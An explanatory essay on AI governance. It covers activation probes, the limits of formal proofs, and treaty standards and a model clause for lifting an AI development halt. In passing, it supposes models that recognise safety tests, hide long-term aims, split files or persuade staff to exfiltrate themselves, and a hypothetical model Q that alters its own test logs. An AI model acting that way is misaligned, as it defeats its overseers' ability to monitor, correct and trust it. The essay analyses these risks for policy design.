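Companies already use a simple form of inspection. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe include a probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations that estimates whether an exchange is harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it picks up some signals that a separate filter misses. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. The whole system flagged only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

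A similar probe might detect that a model suspects a test or is hiding something, even when its answers look fine. That would address the assumption that is hardest to check from outside. But researchers build probes from labeled examples, and although they have plenty of harmful exchanges, they have no confirmed examples of a frontier model with a secret long-term plan. They can train models to have hidden aims and test the probe on those, though an aim that arises naturally might look different inside the model. The rule of three also applies to the probe's miss rate, so a probe that catches all 300 planted examples could still miss 1 percent of similar ones.

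Finke describes a more ambitious condition, under which researchers would have to explain a model's outputs with a complete list of the concepts it uses. There is no agreed definition of such an explanation that is precise enough for a treaty. A partial explanation might be very useful for finding faults, but it would be less informative about rare failures, because the behavior that matters could depend on the unexplained part.

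### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every case, which no number of tests can do. Suppose the company puts a small program between M and the internet, and engineers prove that the program never sends out a file larger than one megabyte. The proof holds even for requests that no tester would think of. But M could cut its files into smaller pieces and send them one by one. The engineers could then prove a limit on the total, and M might still persuade an employee to carry the files out of the building. Both proofs would be correct, but neither would guarantee that M stays where it is, which is what the company wanted.

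Ordinary software can have a security flaw that a correct proof misses. Researchers had proved that WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, kept its encryption keys secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make devices reinstall a key they were already using, which exposed some of the data. The key itself stayed secret, so the attack did not refute the proof. The proof's mathematical model had left out how devices install keys.

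Finke discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms a model has learned and attach proofs that a computer can check before it runs the algorithms. Interpretability researchers would first have to succeed in extracting them, and Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

Writing proofs is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. But mathematicians already knew exactly what had to be proved, which was that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody has an equally exact statement of "people will be able to correct this system", which would have to define correction and describe how people, companies and computers behave.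 People would also have to judge whether such a statement captures what they mean, because a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement it is given.

Engineers can use proofs more easily on the small programs around a model than on the model itself. If they prove that M's requests can't open the files that store M, testers no longer need millions of runs to check that route. Testers can then focus on routes the proof doesn't cover, such as faulty hardware and an employee whom M has persuaded to help.

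## Possible standards for lifting an AI halt

A treaty that halts AI development has to specify how the halt ends. Finke studied how governments might write that provision, starting with a survey of arms-control and environmental treaties. Those treaties run for a fixed term or let countries leave, and none sets a goal that would end the treaty once met.

The 1991 START treaty limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons for 15 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea did so in 2003, though many governments don't recognize the withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

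A security treaty whose restrictions could be lifted on scientific grounds would be unusual. The closest model Finke offers is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what limits to set. The limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would impose the limit first and work out the conditions for relaxing it while it is in force.

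Finke imagines that China and the NATO countries cap the computation used for training and later raise the cap in steps. Four criteria apply to any condition for raising it:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only if the risk really has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording and nothing more.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- Sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
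- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven types of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
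| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's judgment alone, and they aren't entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The table also rates the accuracy of an absence of incidents as medium, although Finke describes it as weak evidence in the text.

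Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The recommended approach is the one Finke could not rate for accuracy, because nobody knows what the new body would propose. The default is also risky, because the agreement would presumably expire if governments agreed on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to resume development could therefore end the halt by rejecting every proposal. The whaling moratorium has the opposite default, so a minority can keep it in place.

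### Six candidate standards

| Standard | What someone must prove | Who supplies the evidence | Who judges it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus | Most qualified researchers think development can go on safely | Researchers | A survey team or expert panel | Choose who counts as qualified, or word the question to suit |
| Numerical risk limit | The chance of catastrophe is below a set figure | Developers and outside risk assessors | A regulator | Press assessors for lower estimates, or leave out a danger |
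| Safety case | A named model is safe enough in a stated setting | The developer | An independent regulator | Describe a narrow setting and let real use drift beyond it |
| Formal guarantee | A mathematical statement about the system | The developer or researchers | A proof checker, and people who decide whether the statement matters | Prove something easier than what people care about |
| Period without serious incidents | Existing systems have done no serious harm for some years | Companies and incident trackers | A treaty body | Hide incidents, or stage one to prolong the halt |
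| Fixed term with renewal | Nothing | Nobody | Governments, when they vote on renewal | Stockpile chips and wait |

### Measuring a scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out that a committee or gatekeeper usually declares such a consensus without measuring opinion across the whole field.

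Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy and wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to create one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organizations nominate the IPCC's experts, who discuss the evidence until they agree instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. The process is careful but slow, and has produced only six full assessments in 37 years. At that pace, an AI panel would be describing models no longer in use. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry funding, though Bommasani thinks it could manage the conflicts of interest.

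A survey is faster. For Vickers, Adamo and colleagues' *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed local scientists and asked them to agree or disagree with one statement, that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of 20,085 scientists, 6,807 answered. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) calls that 33.9 percent response rate a record for a large global survey of scientists.

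Even a record response rate of 33.9 percent leaves a lot of room for error. If 90 percent of those who answered a similar survey agreed that a model was safe, they would make up about 31 percent of everyone invited (0.9 × 33.9). Support in the whole group could be anywhere from 31 percent, if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, to 97 percent, if they all agreed. The truth would probably be well inside that range, but on a topic as divisive as AI, the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

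Medical panels often vote anonymously in several rounds, a technique called the Delphi method, and set a cut-off for agreement by convention. *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery* required 80 percent, while the *Italian Society of Anesthesia, Analgesia, Resuscitation, and Intensive Care expert consensus statement* on lung ultrasound required 75 percent, or 14 of 18 experts. Fourteen out of 18 is 78 percent, so the same vote would have failed under the 80 percent cut-off. Panels can also be careless about disclosing conflicts of interest. *Consensus methods in patellofemoral pain*, a review of 22 expert statements on knee pain, found that 14 disclosed neither conflicts nor funding.

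Deciding whose opinion counts is even harder. *Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19* (2021) describes this problem for the pandemic, when the relevant experts ranged from virologists to social psychologists. The researchers settled for winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine since 2000, which made the group manageable but left out most people who worked on the disease. For AI, a survey of only the people who build frontier models would consist largely of company employees, and a survey of all computer scientists would include many who have never studied the question.

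No version of the survey would find a consensus on safety today. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. If researchers did come to agree that AI was safe, their consensus would only be as good as the evidence they had seen, and developers hold much of that evidence. Surveys would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a particular test can detect a model that hides its aims. A regulator could treat the answers as one input to its decision.

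### A numerical limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping the existential risk each company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

A small monthly risk limit for each company can add up to a large yearly risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 percent. US aviation rules, which the AI Futures Project cites for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits its own figure is enormously high. It chose the figure for a scenario in which the United States acts alone, because it thinks a much stricter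 limit would let China overtake the United States.

How a regulator combines the risk estimates may matter as much as the limit. Suppose nine assessors put the risk of a training run at 0.01 percent and one puts it at 50 percent. The average is about 5 percent, but the median is 0.01 percent. Using the average lets one pessimist block almost any training run, but a regulator that uses the median could ignore the only assessor who had noticed a serious problem.

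Experts support the idea of thresholds more than any particular number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that companies should not set it alone, but they did not agree on how to justify a specific threshold. They also warned that reliable ways to estimate the risk are lacking and that companies may understate it, deliberately or not, to stay below the threshold. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* similarly describes thresholds based on risk as more principled than thresholds based on what a model can do, but harder to use.

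### Safety cases, proofs, quiet periods and fixed terms

A regulator would need a risk limit, or something like one, even to decide whether a safety case is good enough. According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies that regulate the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. Without a set level, a regulator under pressure could accept a weaker case each time.

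Formal guarantees are easier to judge, since a computer can check a proof. Finke suggests that governments could publish a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solution would provide a foundation for safe AI. But AI has become good at writing proofs. If existing models solved the whole list in a few weeks, the halt would end whether or not the list contained the right problems.

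A period without serious incidents is weak evidence for lifting a halt, though an incident is a much stronger reason to suspend a permission already granted. By the rule of three, five years without a catastrophe only put an upper bound of 0.6 on the number of catastrophes per year. The record would also come from models that the halt had kept relatively weak. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident, and Finke cites a count in which malicious actors caused 211 of 370 AI incidents in 2025.

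A fixed term usefully forces governments to make a decision, but it produces no evidence. It may also make the end of the halt more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months. At that rate, developers would have about a thousand times (2^10) as much computing power at the end of a five-year term. The AI Futures Project warns that such a surplus could lead to very fast development.

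### How sure a regulator must be

A risk limit should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If H is the harm from wrongly lifting the halt and D is the loss from wrongly keeping it, lifting the halt is the better choice when p, the probability that development is unsafe, is below D / (D + H).

If H is 999 times D, a regulator should lift the halt only when the chance that development is unsafe is below 0.1 percent. This threshold rises to 2 percent if H is 49 times D, and to 20 percent if H is only four times D. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. By that estimate, the halt would stay in place under all three thresholds.

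People disagree about D as well as p. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong argues that a pause would end the investment boom behind AI and that development might never restart. The writer thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone with that view might well choose a ratio of four. But the investment forecast is speculative, and if development did restart, the loss would be some years of delay.

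No experiment can determine the ratio, because it depends on how people weigh a delayed cure against a small chance of extinction. Two governments could agree that p is 1 percent and still disagree about lifting the halt if one used a ratio of 4 and the other used 999. They would do better to set the threshold in the treaty, before either knows which company will apply first.

The formula also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. It compares lifting the halt now with keeping it for the whole period that D covers, but a regulator can keep it for one more year and then reconsider. Suppose H is 999 times D, D is the loss from ten years of delay, and p is 0.05 percent. Under the formula, lifting the halt is better, because p is below 0.1 percent. But suppose another year of research would expose the danger in half of the cases where development is unsafe, and the regulator would lift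 the halt if the research found nothing.

| Choice | Loss from delay | Expected harm from wrongly lifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | 0 | 0.0005 × 999D ≈ 0.50D | 0.50D |
| Wait a year | About 0.10D | Half as much, 0.25D | 0.35D |

Waiting is better here, even though the risk is already below the threshold. But if the research would expose the danger in only a tenth of unsafe cases, the total for waiting rises to 0.55D and the regulator should lift the halt now. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much researchers can learn, which nobody has measured.

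*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, in which the final model would be 57 times too dangerous for the monthly limit without further safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all available computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If their research were half as productive, they would need about 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 before a rival could take the lead.

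Before each review, a regulator can at least ask researchers what they expect to learn, then compare their answers with what they learned. If they learned almost nothing in a year, the case for waiting another year in the same way would be weaker. It might also mean the problem is harder than they thought, which would raise p.

### A model clause

Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting a halt may include several things:

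- a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored AI project

They leave the details open. If governments required all four, the list would be very hard to complete. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of happening within ten years, the chance of all four happening in that time would be about 6 percent.

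A single procedure could instead use each kind of evidence for a different purpose. The following clause could go into a treaty like theirs, which bans training above 10^24 operations. The figures are examples.

1. **Claim.** A developer may apply for permission to exceed the limit with one named model. The application states the size of the training run, where the model will run, who will use it, what it will be able to reach, and for how long.
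2. **Burden.** The developer must prove that the permission would keep the total risk of losing control, from all permissions in force, below 0.1 percent a year. The estimate must include the chance that the developer's own argument is wrong. If the evidence is too thin for an estimate, the answer is no.
3. **Reviewer.** The treaty's Review Board decides. It has ten members, who serve one term and may hold no financial interest in any developer. Eight must agree to grant a permission. The Board chooses the testers and the developer pays them.
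4. **Reasons.** Within 120 days the Board publishes its decision, its estimate, its reasons and any dissent. If it refuses, it names the missing evidence. It may keep dangerous technical details from the public but not from the treaty's inspectors.
5. **Steps.** A first permission covers only training and testing in a closed facility. Limited use and wider use each need a new decision.
6. **Review.** Every 12 months the Board reviews the limit, the evidence and every permission. If it misses the date, it may grant nothing new, and any government or applicant may ask a tribunal to order the review.
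7. **Suspension.** The Board must suspend a permission at once if the model leaves its permitted setting, hides its actions or does something the application said it could not do, or if the developer withheld a test result. The developer must then apply again.

The sixth paragraph borrows the duty to review from Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement but keeps the halt in force when officials are late. The seventh resembles a proposal in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, under which countries would pause AI when government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The seventh paragraph, however, restores an existing halt for one model after a specific event.

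Requiring eight of ten votes avoids the choice between an average and a median. Blocking a permission would take at least three pessimists. If the United States and China each appointed five members, either country could block every application, so the clause would work only while both wanted some applications to succeed.

### One application under the clause

Suppose a company applies to train a model, Q, with 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. It wants to sell Q for a year as a coding agent with internet access. The company estimates a 5 percent chance that training gives Q dangerous aims and, if it does, a 1 percent chance that the company's safeguards fail. The risk of losing control would be 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent.

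The Board's testers examine smaller models that the company has trained in the same way. The largest of them recognizes about half of the safety tests, so its good behavior proves less than the company thought. The Board sees a 5 percent chance that the company's argument is wrong in some important way. In that case, it thinks, the chance of losing control of a model with internet access would be about 10 percent. The total is

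0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.55%

This is more than five times the limit, so the Board refuses. It publishes the calculation and asks for evidence that would remain valid even if Q recognized every test.

More than 90 percent of the estimated risk comes from doubt about the argument, so a million more clean runs of the same tests would hardly change the estimate. The company needs either a different kind of evidence or a setting where a mistake would do less damage.

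Six months later it applies again, this time only to train Q and test it for six months in a sealed building with no outside connection. The company's own estimate falls to 0.01 percent. It has also tested its safeguards against people who were trying to smuggle a model out, which doesn't depend on how Q behaves. The Board now sees a 3 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 percent chance of losing control if it is:

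0.97 × 0.01% + 0.03 × 1% ≈ 0.04%

Permissions already in force account for another 0.03 percent, so the total is 0.07 percent, which is within the limit. Nine members agree, but the tenth writes that nobody knows whether the last figure should be 1 percent or 20 percent. The Board publishes this dissent. The objection is strong because at 20 percent the estimate for Q would be about 0.6 percent, and the Board would have had to refuse.

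In the fourth month, monitors find that Q has been altering the logs of its own test runs. The company says Q was only tidying up files. The Board suspends the permission anyway, because the company had stated in its application that Q could not change its logs. If the company is right, it has lost time over a harmless fault. But the suspension affects only one model, not the whole industry, and the company will have to explain what happened in its next application.

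### Objections to the clause

Some developers would say that nobody could ever meet this standard. That is currently true for superintelligence, because there is almost no evidence about whether people could regain control of such a system. If H is hundreds of times D, refusing is correct, and supporters of the clause should admit that it amounts to a ban until that evidence exists. The clause is less strict about modest steps beyond today's limit, where developers can offer tests of similar models.

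A long series of small steps could, however, lead to superintelligence without any developer ever having to prove that people can control it. A risk limit of 0.1 percent a year would also allow a total risk of about 2 percent over twenty years. At each step, the Board would have to check whether the evidence from the last model still applied to the next, and refuse permission if it did not.

Others expect companies to meet the standard only on paper, and can point to the companies' existing promises. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta half marks for its pledge to stop developing a model whose critical risks it cannot reduce. Meta describes the pause in detail, but one of its four steps is for Meta to update its own framework. Under the clause, a developer can't end the halt by writing a document, because the Board's testers have to check the claims.

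Not everything can be checked. In the example, the decision depended on two judgments: the chance that the argument was wrong and the harm if it was. A company's lawyers and scientists would concentrate on those two estimates. Publishing them lets other researchers challenge them but doesn't make them more certain. If competent assessors' estimates differed a hundredfold, the Board should treat the evidence as too weak and refuse.

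The reviewers might also come to serve the companies they review. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favorable results, and it warns that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, as a witness that all sides would find credible.

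Single terms, published dissents and a ban on financial interests would make capture harder. A company would have to win over eight members to get an approval, but a government that wanted no development would need only three to block one, so the clause protects better against reckless approvals than endless refusals. A citizens' assembly could reasonably choose the 0.1 percent figure, since that depends on how people value the two kinds of loss, but it would not be well placed to judge whether a test can detect hidden aims.

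The most serious objection is that states outside the agreement will not wait. The threshold formula assumes that keeping the halt prevents the disaster. Let r be the extra chance that someone outside causes it because the halt continues. Keeping the halt then has an expected loss of r × H + (1 − p) × D, and the threshold becomes

p < (D + r × H) / (D + H)

If H is 999 times D, the threshold is still 0.1 percent when r is zero, but it rises to about 5.1 percent when r is 5 percent. A strict standard therefore makes sense only if the agreement includes, or can restrain, nearly everyone able to build a dangerous system.

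Even countries that join a halt may stop waiting for proof. In Gan's model of an agreement between two rival countries, the one that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly broke the pause at the start, but less than 6 months if it did so after two years, because it would have far more computing power by then. The other country would therefore have less time to react and would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth that cost to both countries for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that period would be 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making.

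These figures depend on assumed costs and on the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they are not forecasts. But Finke's five-year term is nearly twice as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's example, even with cheaper monitoring. A halt of that length would probably need limits on the number of chips as well as on training. Scher and colleagues would track chips and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty, but they would let existing chips remain. They accept that this could leave little time to stop a country that broke the agreement.

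The AI Futures Project replies that even a country acting alone has some time. It estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. An agreement with China could add years.

To address the remaining risk, Finke proposes a right to withdraw with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. This right should be separate from the clause for lifting the halt. If a government withdrew to speed up its own development because a rival was catching up, its departure should not count as a finding that any model was safe.
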